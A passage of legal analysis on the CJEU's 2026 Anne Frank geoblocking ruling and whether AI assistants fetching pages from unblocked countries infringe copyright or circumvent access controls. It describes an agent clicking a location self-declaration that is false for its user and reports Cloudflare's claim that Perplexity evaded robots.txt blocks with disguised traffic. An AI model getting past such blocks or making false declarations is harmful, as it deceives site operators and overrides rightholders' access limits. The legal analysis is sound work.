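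This follows from the right on which the Fonds sued, an author's exclusive right under EU law to authorize any communication of their work to the public. A communication to the public requires an act that gives people access to the work, and a public, meaning an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. Offering access is enough, even if nobody opens the page. A website open to the whole world could therefore communicate the diary to the Dutch public as soon as it goes online. The Fonds argued that the same is true of a website whose geoblock can be bypassed.

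### From framed pictures to blocked countries

The Court of Justice (CJEU) based its answer on an earlier dispute about pictures. Stiftung Preußischer Kulturbesitz (SPK), a German heritage foundation that runs an online library, wanted a license to show thumbnails of artists' works. VG Bild-Kunst, which manages copyright for visual artists, would agree only if SPK took technical measures against framing. A website that frames a picture displays it inside its own page, while the visitor's browser loads it from the original site.

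Earlier rulings had let websites link to or frame a work that the copyright holder had put online without restrictions, because the holder had intended it for all internet users and the link or frame reached no new public. In *VG Bild-Kunst v SPK* (2021), the CJEU held that this reasoning does not apply once the holder has taken measures against framing. The holder has then confined the work to visitors of one website, and anyone who frames it elsewhere shows it to a new public and needs permission.

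The Court added that a holder can limit consent in this way only through effective technological measures, the access controls that EU copyright legislation protects. Without them, other people, especially individual users, might find it hard to tell whether the holder objected. The barrier therefore provides evidence of the holder's intent as well as restricting access.

In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the CJEU applied this reasoning to countries. A publisher who uses an effective geoblock shows that it intends to give access only to people in the countries left open. Internet users in the blocked country are not part of the public, so the site makes no communication to the public there.

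The two situations are less alike than the Court's brief explanation suggests. VG Bild-Kunst spoke for copyright holders who wanted to limit a permission. The Stichting and its partners had no Dutch rights to license and limited their audience to avoid liability. Wolters Kluwer's *Targeting the Right Question*, a commentary published before the judgment, objected that courts would have to reinterpret the idea of a new public to apply it to such a publisher. The EU definition of an effective measure also refers to controls that rightholders apply. The Court relied on analogy to address this. That is enough to protect the publisher, but it may cause difficulty if somebody sues a person for bypassing the block.

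### The duty to block

The manuscripts are still under copyright in the Netherlands because the EU did not fully harmonize copyright terms. Member states could keep a longer term if it was already running on July 1, 1995, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Targeting?* (2026). Parts of the manuscripts first appeared in a 1986 critical edition, and the older Dutch rules gave posthumous publications a separate term.

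The website's domain belongs to one of the Stichting's partners, an association registered in Belgium. In November 2021 the Fonds demanded that the publishers stop, and then asked the Dutch courts for an interim order. It lost twice, because the judges thought the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Dutch Supreme Court saw a problem whether or not access by VPN counted as publication in the Netherlands. If it did, one country's copyright could make it practically impossible to put a work online anywhere in the EU. If it did not, the Fonds might lose control of the work in the one country where it still had rights.

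The rule with the widest consequences, in paragraph 42 of the judgment, applies to anyone who puts a work online and knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it is out of copyright in some member states but not in another. That person must use effective technological measures to limit access to people connecting from states where the work is in the public domain. Such a geoblock is a defense against a claim of infringement in the state where copyright continues. Without it, the publisher gives all internet users access to the work and infringes copyright in that state.

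### How good the block has to be

The Court indicated that a geoblock like the Stichting's should qualify if it is "state of the art" and suited to preventing unauthorized access. It did not define that phrase in technical terms. A national court must consider how well the measure works, what it costs, how easily people can get round it, and whether another measure would protect the copyright holder comparably while interfering less with lawful readers. It must also consider technological change. The Dutch Supreme Court must now apply this standard, and the parties could still argue about, for example, how often a publisher must update its location database or whether it should refuse addresses known to belong to VPN services.

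VPN use is not decisive by itself, because any technological measure can fail. In paragraphs 51 and 52, the CJEU reasoned that if a modern geoblock lost its legal effect whenever somebody could get round it, the Fonds could in practice restrict free access in Belgium, where it has no right to do so. This would extend Dutch copyright too far beyond the Netherlands. The court also refused to require passwords, subscriptions or something like the dedicated terminals in libraries. These might keep out more Dutch readers, but they would also deprive Belgians of free access to a public domain work.

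As a second safeguard, the site shows visitors from an open country a page that asks where they are, with a green box for those in a public-domain country and a red box for everyone else. It warns that a false answer could make them liable for infringement. In paragraph 54, the Court held that this is not an effective measure because it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. Advocate General Rantos, whose non-binding opinion preceded the judgment, had thought that such measures could at least add to the deterrent effect. Publishers may therefore have some reason to keep the page, but it cannot replace the geoblock.

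In the running example, an assistant connecting from Belgium would also encounter the box. A simple fetcher might retrieve only the warning, but an assistant that operates a browser could click the green box and reach the manuscripts. By clicking, it would make a declaration that is true of the server in Belgium but false of the user in the Netherlands.

### Does the ruling turn the targeting test around?

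An example illustrates Smith's objection that the Court rejected or inverted the targeting test. Suppose an archive in Liège puts a local writer's letters online in French, knowing that an old transitional rule still protects them in the Netherlands. The archive has almost no Dutch visitors and has done nothing to attract any. A targeting test would require a Dutch claimant to show some positive conduct directed at the Netherlands, so the archive could leave its website unchanged. Under paragraph 42, it must block access from the Netherlands or infringe Dutch copyright.

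Smith argues that this treats accessibility as enough or, equivalently, infers targeting from the absence of a geoblock. He also finds the Court's balancing circular. The judges weighed the Fonds's interest in keeping the work from being freely accessible in the Netherlands against the public's interest in reading it elsewhere. But the dispute was about whether a copyright holder has a legitimate interest in preventing mere accessibility. The judges also did not explain why this right should work differently from trademarks and database rights, for which the Court has long required targeting.

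English courts may consider new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice but do not have to follow them, so *TuneIn* remains good law in Britain. Under the same conditions, the archive in Liège could ignore a British copyright but would have to respect a Dutch one. Publishers who serve readers in both places will probably follow the stricter rule because running one system is easier.

Critics also worry that cautious publishers will block too many countries. Freshfields, writing after Rantos had proposed a similar approach, predicted "precautionary geoblocking", in which website operators would close their sites to most of Europe and open them only to countries where they had checked the copyright position. Checking Germany or France may be worth the expense, but a small museum might not bother with Malta, Luxembourg or Estonia. Readers there would lose access to works that are lawful in their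 countries.

One advantage of the Court's test, as Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* points out, is that a judge can apply it more easily than an open-ended inquiry into whom a website addresses. Even Freshfields, which prefers a flexible targeting test, concedes that the usual signs of whom a site targets are unreliable. A page in German could be for readers in half a dozen countries, a .org address belongs to no country, and many sites that offer copyright works sell nothing. Without its geoblock, the Anne Frank site would have been a hard case, because its publisher is in Amsterdam and its domain belongs to a Belgian association.

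The same commentary praises the ruling for protecting the public domain, because otherwise the longest copyright term in any member state could become the effective term across the EU. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect geoblock, but not to require one. Under a targeting test, the Stichting's geoblock would probably also have protected it. The case for making geoblocks compulsory has to rest on certainty and on the risk that publishers would otherwise avoid liability by leaving out country-specific features while still serving readers everywhere.

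Smith is right about the change in principle. The cost to publishers will depend largely on what courts expect them to know about foreign copyright.

### What the ruling leaves open

The Stichting could not have pleaded ignorance, because an Amsterdam court had ruled in 2015 that parts of the diary were still under copyright. Most libraries and archives have no such judgment to consult, and they often hold material that is plainly out of copyright at home but would need a specialist to establish its status elsewhere. The Court did not say how much research a publisher must do before it "ought reasonably" to know. It borrowed the phrase from a case about hyperlinks. A person who posts a link usually knows little about the rights in the material, but an institution that scans and publishes a whole work can fairly be expected to make some inquiries. Smith notes that it is unclear whether a knowledge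 condition will apply in other cross-border situations.

The answer to the Dutch court also covers only works published free of charge. The judges rejected passwords and subscriptions because these would have ended free access in Belgium. That reason is weak for a service whose readers already log in and pay. Such a service has its customers' billing addresses, and a court might expect it to check them as well as IP addresses. Many AI assistants also have paying subscribers, so a provider that claimed to exclude a country might face a stricter standard than the Stichting did.

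The ruling is also about differences among member states. The Court did not say whether a website operator in New York or Belgrade has the same duty to block, and Smith regards the point as unsettled.

### Streams from Serbia and Poland

An earlier case, *Grand Production*, would have tested both a foreign site and a paid service. A Serbian company produced entertainment programs that a Serbian broadcaster showed in Serbia. GO4YU, a streaming platform in Belgrade, was allowed to retransmit them in Serbia and Montenegro but had to block them elsewhere. Related companies in Austria sold subscriptions to the platform. The producer sued in Austria, alleging that viewers were bypassing the block and that GO4YU knew it.

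Lundstedt (2022), in *AG Szpunar on the Territorial Scope of the Right of Communication*, describes Advocate General Szpunar's advice to the Court of Justice that a platform retransmitting a foreign broadcast communicates it to the public in the EU if people there can open it without restriction. If the platform uses a geoblock, in his view, it addresses only viewers in the countries left open. Knowing that some people evade the block does not make the operator liable unless it has "deliberately applied ineffective" measures. The Austrian court that referred the questions later withdrew them, so the Court of Justice never ruled.

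Szpunar's opinion suggests that EU copyright can reach an unblocked platform outside the EU, but the opinion is not binding. Lundstedt agreed with him about effective geoblocks but criticized his reasoning about unblocked sites. She argued that a site should not automatically infringe in every member state where people can open it just because it fails to block them. She was surprised that he had not discussed *Football Dataco* or *L'Oréal*.

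The Court's standard is also stricter than the one its advisers proposed. Rantos, like Szpunar, would have held a publisher liable only for deliberately ineffective measures, according to TorrentFreak's *Adviser of EU's Highest Court Backs VPN Neutrality*. The Court asked instead whether the block is state of the art. A publisher that relies in good faith on an outdated location database may therefore be liable under the Court's test, though the advisers' test would have protected it.

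American courts have ruled on a foreign broadcaster's streams that were not blocked in the United States. Telewizja Polska (TV Polska), Poland's public broadcaster, had given a Canadian company, Spanski Enterprises, the exclusive right to show certain programs in North and South America. TV Polska's website therefore blocked viewers there, and its system set each episode to "minus America" by default. In late 2011, Spanski's lawyers found that they could watch some episodes while in the United States. The trial court found that TV Polska employees had deliberately removed the restriction and that the broadcaster had later altered records to hide this. It awarded $60,000 for each of 51 episodes, or $3.06 million.

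In *Spanski Enterprises, Inc. v. Telewizja Polska, S.A.* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected TV Polska's argument on appeal that American copyright law did not apply because the company had done everything in Poland. The court accepted for the sake of argument that the statute does not apply abroad, but found that the infringement took place in the United States, because a performance consists of showing a program's images and the images appeared on screens there. The judges were also concerned that, on TV Polska's theory, a pirate could escape American copyright law by moving its servers abroad, and a television station in San Diego could stop paying for licenses by moving its antenna to Tijuana.

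*D.C. Circuit Makes Geoblocking De Facto Mandatory for Copyright Law Purposes* (2018), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, concluded that foreign websites must now arguably block American visitors to avoid liability. The court stated its holding more narrowly, for a foreign broadcaster that "directs" infringing performances into the United States. The guest post's reading is still reasonable, because the court located the infringement on the viewer's screen and would have done so even if TV Polska had never set up a block. The deliberate removal of the block was important to the size of the award.

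TV Polska warned that this logic could make a foreign site liable even if it conscientiously blocked Americans and one of them got through. The court declined to decide that case but suggested that the site might argue that its conduct was not the proximate cause of the American performance, or that an American court lacked jurisdiction over it. This protection is weaker than what the Stichting received, because in the EU an effective geoblock means that the site has made no communication to the public in the blocked country. An American court could still find that an infringing performance took place on an American screen, and would then have to decide who was responsible.

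### When the publisher is based in the country it blocks

A pending trademark case concerns whether a geoblock protects a business that operates from the country it has blocked. *Geo-blocked but still infringing?* (Pemsel, 2026) describes the dispute, which is between two Austrian barrel makers. One owns the Austrian trademark PAUSCHA. The other sells barrels abroad through the website pauscha.at and has no customers in Austria. After losing a preliminary ruling, the seller blocked Austrian IP addresses and added a notice that the site was not intended for the Austrian market. The trademark owner seeks an order that would stop the seller from using the pauscha.at address anywhere. The Austrian court has asked the Court of Justice whether the territorial limits of trademark law rule out such an order.

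Pemsel thinks the case would be fairly easy if the defendant were based abroad, because little besides the .at ending would then connect the website to Austria. But the defendant runs its site and sells from Austria, and EU trademark law treats some acts there as infringing even when the goods are for export. So targeting arguably matters only when the disputed conduct happens in another country.

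The Stichting is in a comparable position, since it works in Amsterdam and blocks the Netherlands. The Anne Frank ruling concerns only communication to the public. Dutch law also gives the copyright holder control over reproduction, and a geoblock would not by itself excuse copies made in Amsterdam. Similarly, blocking Dutch users from an assistant's answer would not determine whether the provider could lawfully copy the text onto a server in the Netherlands.

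EU Regulation 2018/302 prohibits traders from blocking or limiting a customer's access to their website because of the customer's nationality, residence or place of establishment. Matheson's *IP rights in a borderless internet*, a law firm's commentary, notes that traders may still block access when this is necessary to comply with EU or national law. The Austrian court has raised the possibility that the barrel maker's geoblock breaches the regulation. The regulation is less of a risk for the manuscripts site because, as Freshfields points out, it does not apply to digital content under copyright. Even if it did, the site could cite the duty to block in paragraph 42.

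### The manuscripts site and the assistant's Dutch reader

The manuscripts site cannot detect that the assistant's Belgian server is acting for somebody in Amsterdam. If the geoblock is state of the art, the Stichting and its partners have still addressed only the public in countries where the site is not blocked, even if a summary later appears on a Dutch screen. Their position is at least as good as when a Dutch reader uses a VPN, because the assistant's user receives text written by another company's system rather than the site's own pages.

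The Fonds could respond that a block is no longer state of the art once assistants regularly carry text across it. This argument has some support, because the Court told judges to consider technological development and ways around a measure. Some providers publish their fetchers' addresses, so the site could easily refuse those fetchers. Belgians could then no longer ask such an assistant about the manuscripts, but they could still read them for free in an ordinary browser, so the burden would be lighter than requiring a password from everyone. However, the Court tied effectiveness to blocking access to the website from the protected country, and the geoblock still does that. A Dutch court would probably hesitate to hold the publishers responsible for another company's choice of server location. That could change if providers began reliably telling sites the user's country and the publishers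 ignored this information.

The operator of a site without a geoblock would be in a much weaker position. If it knew about the Dutch copyright, it would be infringing through its open website, even if no assistant ever visited.

If the geoblock is effective, the Fonds has to bring its claim against the user or the assistant's provider. *VG Bild-Kunst* offers some support for such a claim, because under its reasoning a third party may itself need permission to bring a work to people outside the public for which a site made it available. Before the judgment, Rosati (2026) predicted in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* that an accessibility approach would let copyright holders sue over AI output wherever people could access it, no matter where the developer kept its servers. She left open whether the developer, the user or both would be responsible. The Court has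 excused VPN providers even where a geoblock is ineffective, because they supply a tool and do not themselves give access to the work. An assistant's provider may find it harder to argue this, since its own server requests the page and its model writes the answer.

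## Whether the user or the provider performs the retrieval

A provider sued by the Anne Frank Fonds would argue that the user in Amsterdam retrieved the page and that the assistant was only a tool, like a browser or a VPN. The Fonds would argue that the provider retrieved it, because the provider's system chose the manuscripts site, its server in Belgium received the text and its model wrote the summary. Both accounts accurately describe part of what happened, and a court would have to decide which part matters in law.

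The answer affects which country's law applies to whom. If the user retrieved the content, the person who acted was in the Netherlands, and Dutch law is the obvious law to apply to them. The user may also have a defense that a company lacks, because EU law lets member states exempt copies that individuals make for private, non-commercial use. The provider would then be liable, if at all, only for helping the user, and national laws on that kind of liability differ.

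If the provider performed the retrieval, a court could apply Belgian law to the provider's copying and Dutch law to its delivery of the summary. The user might then have done nothing that copyright law regulates.

### Why the Court excused VPN providers

In its third question in the Anne Frank case, the Dutch Supreme Court asked whether the publisher or the VPN provider would be responsible if Dutch readers' use of VPNs meant that the manuscripts had been communicated to the Dutch public. The question arises only if the geoblock is ineffective, but the CJEU answered it in paragraphs 57 to 64 because the Dutch court still had to assess the geoblock.

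It held that the publisher would be responsible and the VPN provider would not. VPNs are lawful technical tools, and supplying one does not in itself give anyone access to a protected work, even if the company knows that some customers will use it to reach works without permission. The company therefore does not play the "indispensable role" that the Court requires.

That phrase is misleading if taken literally, because a Dutch reader cannot open the manuscripts site without a VPN, which makes the VPN indispensable in the ordinary sense. In paragraph 30, the Court described an act of communication as a deliberate intervention to give people access to a work, in full knowledge of the consequences. Supplying equipment that makes access possible is not enough, even if nobody could get access without it.

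In *"Anne Frank Fonds" (CJEU Case C-788/24)*, the law firm Wolf Theiss compares this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which generally protects intermediaries that neither initiate nor control a transmission. The firm also warns that a VPN provider takes a greater risk if it advertises a way around territorial copyright restrictions. The same warning would apply to an AI provider that advertised its assistant's ability to read blocked pages.

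Some of the Court's reasons also apply to assistants. An assistant is as lawful as a VPN, and a provider would not become responsible merely by knowing that some users ask about blocked material. But a VPN does not choose the site, and it normally cannot read a page sent over an encrypted connection. An assistant's provider holds the page's text, and its model selects what is relevant and writes something new. The provider could argue that the user initiated the process, but it could hardly deny having control over what it sent.

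The provider's best argument is that it did not act "in full knowledge of the consequences," because nobody at the company knew that this user had asked about this book or that Dutch copyright in it runs until 2037. The manuscripts site makes this argument harder because the page that asks visitors where they are also lists the countries where the edition is in the public domain, and the Belgian server would receive that list. If the provider also estimated that the user is in the Netherlands, its system would have both facts needed to identify the problem. It is unclear whether a court would treat text in a model's input as something the company knew.

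In *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach*, another law firm, CMS, expects the ruling to help with AI tools "only at the margins," for example in identifying an answer's audience. It predicts a detailed inquiry into how each system is built and what it does at the training, retrieval and output stages. CMS wrote this while the Court was still considering *Like Company v Google*, a case about chatbot answers in which the Advocate General proposed a test for the provider's responsibility.

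### Who records a television program?

Courts had faced this question with video recorders. Someone who records a program on a machine at home has clearly made the recording. In the 2000s, companies began keeping the machines on their own premises and letting customers operate them remotely. When broadcasters sued, the companies argued that their customers still made the recordings. An assistant's live fetch similarly uses a company's machine for something people could do at home.

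#### The United States: who gave the command?

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that customers would operate with a remote control, with the hard disks kept at its own facility. Film studios and television networks sued. In *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, asked whose "volitional conduct" caused each copy. Cablevision designed and ran the system, but the customer ordered it to copy a particular program. The court held that the customer made the copy, just as the person who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the recording, whoever owns the machine.

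The judges distinguished between asking an employee to make a copy and commanding a machine to make one. If a professor gives a copy shop readings to turn into course packs, the shop counts as making the copies because its employees choose to operate the copier. A machine that automatically obeys commands makes no such choice. A language model fits neither description well. No employee handles the user's request, but the model interprets it, decides whether to search and picks a page. A judge who thought that only people can act with volition would not treat the model's choice of page as a volitional act by the provider, but the user did not pick the page either.

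The opinion is clearer about indexes. Cablevision's system passed every channel through temporary memory in case a customer wanted to record something. Nobody disputed that Cablevision was responsible for this step, since it happened before any customer asked and would have happened if none had. The company avoided liability because no piece of data stayed in that memory for more than 1.2 seconds, which the court considered too short to count as a copy. A crawler that builds a search index also copies pages before anyone asks, and the index keeps them much longer. An American court that followed *Cartoon Network* would therefore probably treat the index as the provider's own copying, even if it attributed live fetches to users.

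The ruling also has limits. The court did not decide whether Cablevision was liable for contributing to its customers' copying, because the studios had agreed not to argue that it was. The court also said that the person who makes a copy need not be the one who performs the program when it is played back.

The Supreme Court considered who performs a work in *American Broadcasting v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber clicked on a program, the system assigned that person an antenna, made a personal copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the live broadcast. Aereo argued that only its subscribers were transmitting, because the equipment did nothing until they clicked.

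Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Breyer, writing for them, compared Aereo to the early cable companies, which Congress had deliberately brought under copyright law in 1976. Cable subscribers had also chosen what to watch, by turning a knob, and Breyer saw no important difference between turning a knob and clicking. He noted that under the 1976 law both the broadcaster and the viewer of a program perform it. A court can therefore hold a company responsible even if its customer also played a part.

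Breyer added that with other services, the user's role in choosing the content might affect whether the provider performs. Justice Scalia, in dissent, would have decided the question by who chooses the content. In his view, a copy shop is not directly liable for what its customers copy, but a video-on-demand service is directly liable because it selects the films it offers. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

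Scalia's approach favors automated services more than the majority's does, but it would still cause problems for the provider of an assistant that chooses its own sources. Aereo's subscribers picked every program they watched, while a person who asks an assistant a question usually doesn't pick the pages it retrieves. The provider could reply that it did not choose what was available, since other people put the pages on the web. That reply is fair when the user supplies the address, but less so when the provider's system has searched the web and selected five pages. *Aereo* also concerned the performance of images and sounds, so a court could apply its reasoning to written answers only by analogy.

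#### The European Union: who gave access?

VCAST, a British company, recorded free Italian television for its customers. A customer chose a program or a time slot on VCAST's website. VCAST then received the broadcast with its own antennas and saved it in online storage that the customer had bought from another company. VCAST argued that the customer made the recording and could rely on the exception for private copies.

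In *VCAST v RTI* (2017), the CJEU accepted that customers chose the programs and that people may use someone else's equipment to make private copies. VCAST lost because it also gave customers access to the programs, which was a communication to the public that required the broadcasters' permission. *EU copyright law and the Cloud*, by Quintais and Rendas, notes that the Advocate General would have let the private copying exception cover cloud copying in general, but not VCAST's service. A company that stores material its customers already have is therefore in a better legal position than one that obtains it for them.

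An assistant's live fetch is more like VCAST's service, because the provider uses its own server to get the page. Under *VCAST*, the user's choice of page would not help the provider much. The provider could still point out that VCAST supplied whole programs, whereas an assistant may supply a paragraph about a page. If that paragraph contains nothing protected by copyright, it doesn't matter for this claim who delivered it.

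In *Ocilion v Seven.One* (2023), the supplier was further removed from the viewer. Ocilion, an Austrian company, sold an internet television system with a recorder to businesses such as telephone companies and hotels, which offered it to their own customers. Some ran the equipment on their own premises, and Ocilion ran it in the cloud for others. When a viewer recorded a program, the system kept a single copy and let everyone else who wanted that recording use it.

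The CJEU refused to treat the shared recording as a private copy. Viewers programmed the recordings themselves, but the system made each one available to an indeterminate number of people for commercial purposes. Similarly, if an AI assistant fetches a page for one user and reuses the cached text for the next hundred, its provider cannot easily claim that each user made a private copy.

Ocilion won on the equipment it supplied for businesses to run themselves. The Court held that those businesses, not Ocilion, gave viewers access to the programs. Ocilion had no link to the viewers and, as far as the Court could tell, no influence over which programs they could replay. The equipment seemed necessary for watching the recordings, but that did not make Ocilion's role "indispensable" in the legal sense.

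A company that publishes a model for download could make the same argument if a customer runs the model and connects it to a separate search tool. OpenAI and Anthropic could not make it when their own servers fetch pages for their subscribers. It is harder to classify a business that builds an assistant on one of their models and uses the model company's fetching tool. The business deals with the users, as the hotels did, but the model company's server still fetches the pages.

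#### Japan: who fed the machine?

Two Japanese services let people abroad watch Japanese television, so their cases are geographically closest to the running example. *Japanese Court* (Manry, 2011) reported that one of them, Maneki TV, sent programs to overseas users in real time. According to *TV broadcasts and the Internet* (The Japan Times, 2011), the lower courts had found no infringement because an individual carried out each transfer and only that person could receive the program. On January 18, 2011, Japan's Supreme Court ruled against the company, which had connected the antenna to the transmitters and the internet.

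Two days later the Supreme Court ruled on Rokuraku II, a pair of recorders. One stayed in Japan, connected to a television antenna, and the customer kept the other, which could be abroad. The customer used the second recorder to choose what the first would record, and the first sent the recording over the internet. The company charged a monthly rental of 6,825 to 8,925 yen. The Intellectual Property High Court had decided that the company merely helped customers do their own recording, even if it managed the recorders in Japan.

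The Supreme Court disagreed, in a judgment that WIPO publishes in English translation. It held that a company makes the recording if it receives the broadcasts and feeds them into a recorder under its management and control, even if the customer gives the command. Without the company's work at that moment, the command would not produce a recording. The court sent the case back for the lower court to establish who managed the recorders.

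Justice Kanetsuki, concurring, thought it unrealistic to treat the service as a collection of private acts by its customers, because they were paying for a way to watch Japanese television. Viewers outside Japan could not receive the broadcasts at home, and setting up their own recorder in Japan would have been expensive and troublesome.

This reasoning fits an assistant well, because the user gives the command but the provider gets the text and feeds it into a machine the provider controls. The reasoning fits best when the page is blocked in the user's country, since the user's own browser could not have opened it. It is weaker for a page that anyone can open, where the provider mainly saves the user some reading.

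But the Japanese approach would help the Fonds less than it helped the broadcasters. The recorders were in Japan, where the programs were protected. If an assistant's provider is the one that copies the manuscripts, it copies them in Belgium, where they are in the public domain. To win under Dutch copyright law, the Fonds would have to base its claim on the delivery of the answer to the Netherlands.

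### The argument that a user-triggered fetch is not crawling

Providers also make the tool argument outside court, as OpenAI and Google do in their policies on robots.txt. Perplexity argued it at greater length in August 2025, in a public dispute with Cloudflare. It said that a crawler systematically visits huge numbers of pages to build a database, whereas its assistant opens a page to answer a question somebody has just asked. According to Perplexity, the assistant doesn't store the text or train on it.

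Cloudflare had tested this by setting up new websites that were not in any search engine and using robots.txt to exclude all robots. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers contained details from them. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's named fetchers, requests arrived from unlisted addresses, labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare argued that a website's owner was entitled to refuse an automated visitor even if a person had sent it. It pointed out that ChatGPT had obeyed robots.txt in the same test, which took place before OpenAI changed its policy.

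Publishers' main concern is losing readers. In *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, the publishers complained that Perplexity encouraged people to "skip the links." Publishers do not accept that an assistant's fetch is equivalent to a reader's visit, because somebody who reads the assistant's answer may never visit the site, where they might have seen advertisements and an offer to subscribe.

A live fetch differs from crawling, as providers argue, because a user requested it, and under *Cartoon Network* that could make the user responsible for the copy. But customers also triggered every transmission or recording in *Aereo*, *VCAST* and *Rokuraku II*, and none of those courts treated that as decisive. The user's request also doesn't determine whether a publisher has to allow the fetch, just as a shop can refuse to serve a courier even though a customer sent them.

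The argument also makes it harder for a provider to rely on the location of its server. If the visit to the manuscripts site was the user's, it came from the Netherlands, and the geoblock was supposed to block it. For a court to treat the visit as Belgian, the provider has to claim the server's work as its own. It could argue that the user made the request and the server made the copy, but this would concede that the provider did part of the retrieval, and the Fonds could then ask who delivered the result.

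### From a pasted link to a long errand

The answer also depends on how much the user decided. The table applies the tests from these cases to three kinds of request, assuming the assistant runs on the provider's servers.

| Question a court might ask | User pastes a link | User asks an open question | Agent works through many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered this copy? (*Cartoon Network*) | The user | Unclear, since the user asked for an answer rather than a page | Usually unclear, since the user set only the goal |
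| Who chose the content? (the *Aereo* dissent) | The user | Mostly the provider's system | Mostly the provider's system |
| Who obtained the content and fed it in? (*Rokuraku II*) | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Who gave the user access? (*VCAST*, *Ocilion*) | Probably the provider | The provider | The provider |

#### The user pastes a link

Suppose the Dutch user tries to open the manuscripts site, sees the message denying access, and pastes the address into an assistant instead of using a VPN. The provider's argument that the user performed the retrieval is strongest here, because the user chose the page and knew it was blocked. An American court might well say that the user made any copy. A European court would probably still ask whose server fetched the page and who delivered the answer.

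The provider's position also depends on what the user asks for. If the user wants the text word for word, the assistant does little more than relay it and so most resembles a VPN, but the provider is also delivering the protected work itself. If the user wants a short summary, the provider does more of the writing but may deliver less material that copyright protects.

#### The user asks an open question

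A user who asks what Anne Frank wrote about her mother may never have heard of the manuscripts site, and the model might use that site, a newspaper article or both. It would be odd to say that the user chose to fetch a blocked page without knowing it existed. The provider is more naturally seen as the one retrieving the page, even though it did not choose that page in advance.

Providers could object that search engines also select pages in response to open questions. But a traditional search engine sends the user to the website, where the geoblock still applies. Someone who reads an assistant's answer may never find out about the geoblock.

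The user and the provider could also be responsible for different acts. A court could decide that the user caused the copying by asking the question but that the provider communicated the answer, much as the Second Circuit treated copying and performance separately. The finding on communication would matter more to the Fonds, because the answer, unlike the copy on the server, reached the Netherlands.

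#### An agent works through many steps

Suppose the user tells an agent to compare the versions of the diary and save every passage that differs. The agent might run several searches, open dozens of pages, click the green box on the manuscripts site and save extracts to a file. The user chose the goal and will keep the file, but may not know about any of the pages the agent opened. If a human researcher had done this work, nobody would say the client had personally opened each page. The Second Circuit drew its contrast between an employee and an obedient machine in 2008, when a machine could not carry out such a task by itself.

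A provider might ask the user to approve important steps. If the agent showed the user the site's warning and the user falsely replied that they were in Belgium, the user would bear much more of the responsibility for the declaration. A general instruction to "do the research" is much weaker evidence that the user chose to make that declaration.

The position changes if the agent controls a browser on the user's computer. The manuscripts site would refuse the request, but a page from another site would arrive on the user's machine over the user's connection. Under *VCAST* and *Rokuraku II*, that is a good reason to say the user obtained the page. The provider's model would still write the answer. The user's permission may also not be enough to let the agent access the website, an issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent.

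## Whether fetching from an unblocked location is circumvention

The manuscripts site admits the assistant's Belgian server, so its material reaches a reader in Amsterdam whom the publishers meant to exclude. Many countries have laws against circumventing technical barriers around copyright works and against accessing computers without permission. A provider could break either kind of law by fetching the material, regardless of what its model then writes.

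### The machine that connects and the person it serves

The provider would focus on the machine that fetches the content. A geoblock checks the address of whatever connects to the site, and the machine's address is genuine. If a librarian in Antwerp read the manuscripts and described them over the phone to a friend in Amsterdam, nobody would accuse the librarian of circumvention.

The Fonds would focus on where the user is, since publishers use the IP address only as a stand-in for the reader's location. The CJEU described the Anne Frank geoblock as a process that allows or prevents access according to the user's location, judged from the IP address they connect with. The comparison with VPNs also supports this view. If only the machine's location counted, hardly anything would circumvent a geoblock, because a VPN server in Brussels has a genuine Belgian address too. Yet the Court repeatedly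 used the word "circumvent" for Dutch readers who rely on such a server.

The provider could reply that a VPN user opens the website, while the assistant's user receives an answer about it. This is a good argument when the assistant gives a two-sentence summary, which resembles the librarian's phone call, but a poor one when it relays the text word for word. The user's intent also matters. A Dutch reader who opens the site through a VPN means to get past the block, but someone who asks what Anne Frank wrote about her mother may not know that a block exists.

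Judging circumvention by the user's location rather than the server's better fits the purpose of a geoblock. But that test alone would make a provider liable for an ordinary network arrangement even if it never realized the arrangement bypassed a geoblock. Much therefore depends on whether the law also considers what the provider knew.

### The European rule

Article 6(1) of Directive 2001/29, the EU's main copyright directive, requires member states to give legal protection against circumvention. A claimant has to establish four things:

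- There was a technological measure, which Article 6(3) defines as technology designed, in its normal operation, to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright holder has not authorized.
- The measure was effective, a standard that a state-of-the-art geoblock can meet.
- The defendant circumvented it.
- The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were pursuing that objective.

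All sides in the Anne Frank case accepted that the geoblock is a technological measure. Whether it is effective is harder to establish in a claim against an AI provider, because Article 6(3) refers to a use "controlled by the rightholders". The provider could argue that the Fonds cannot rely on a geoblock that it did not install and has spent years calling inadequate. The CJEU applied Article 6(3) to the geoblock only by analogy, and nobody had asked it whether a reader who gets past the block breaches Article 6(1). A Dutch court would probably still protect the block, because otherwise publishers would have a duty to install a measure that anyone could lawfully bypass.

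The directive does not define circumvention, so both readings remain open and many cases would depend on what the provider knew. A provider that put its servers in Belgium for cost or speed, and sends every question through them, is not trying to get past a Dutch geoblock. Its position would be much worse if its system responded to a refusal in one country by sending the request from another. Between these cases, a provider may have reasonable grounds to know that it is getting past a geoblock because its system holds both the user's location and the site's list of permitted countries.

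The user may know more than the provider. Someone who sees the site's refusal message and then pastes the address into an assistant is clearly trying to get past the block, and the Fonds could argue that this person circumvented it with the provider's help. However, copyright holders rarely gain much by suing individual readers.

Article 6(2) separately covers companies that supply circumvention tools and services. It applies if they promote the tool or service for circumvention or design it mainly for that purpose, or if it has little other commercial use. A general-purpose assistant meets none of these conditions unless its provider advertises it as a way past geoblocks.

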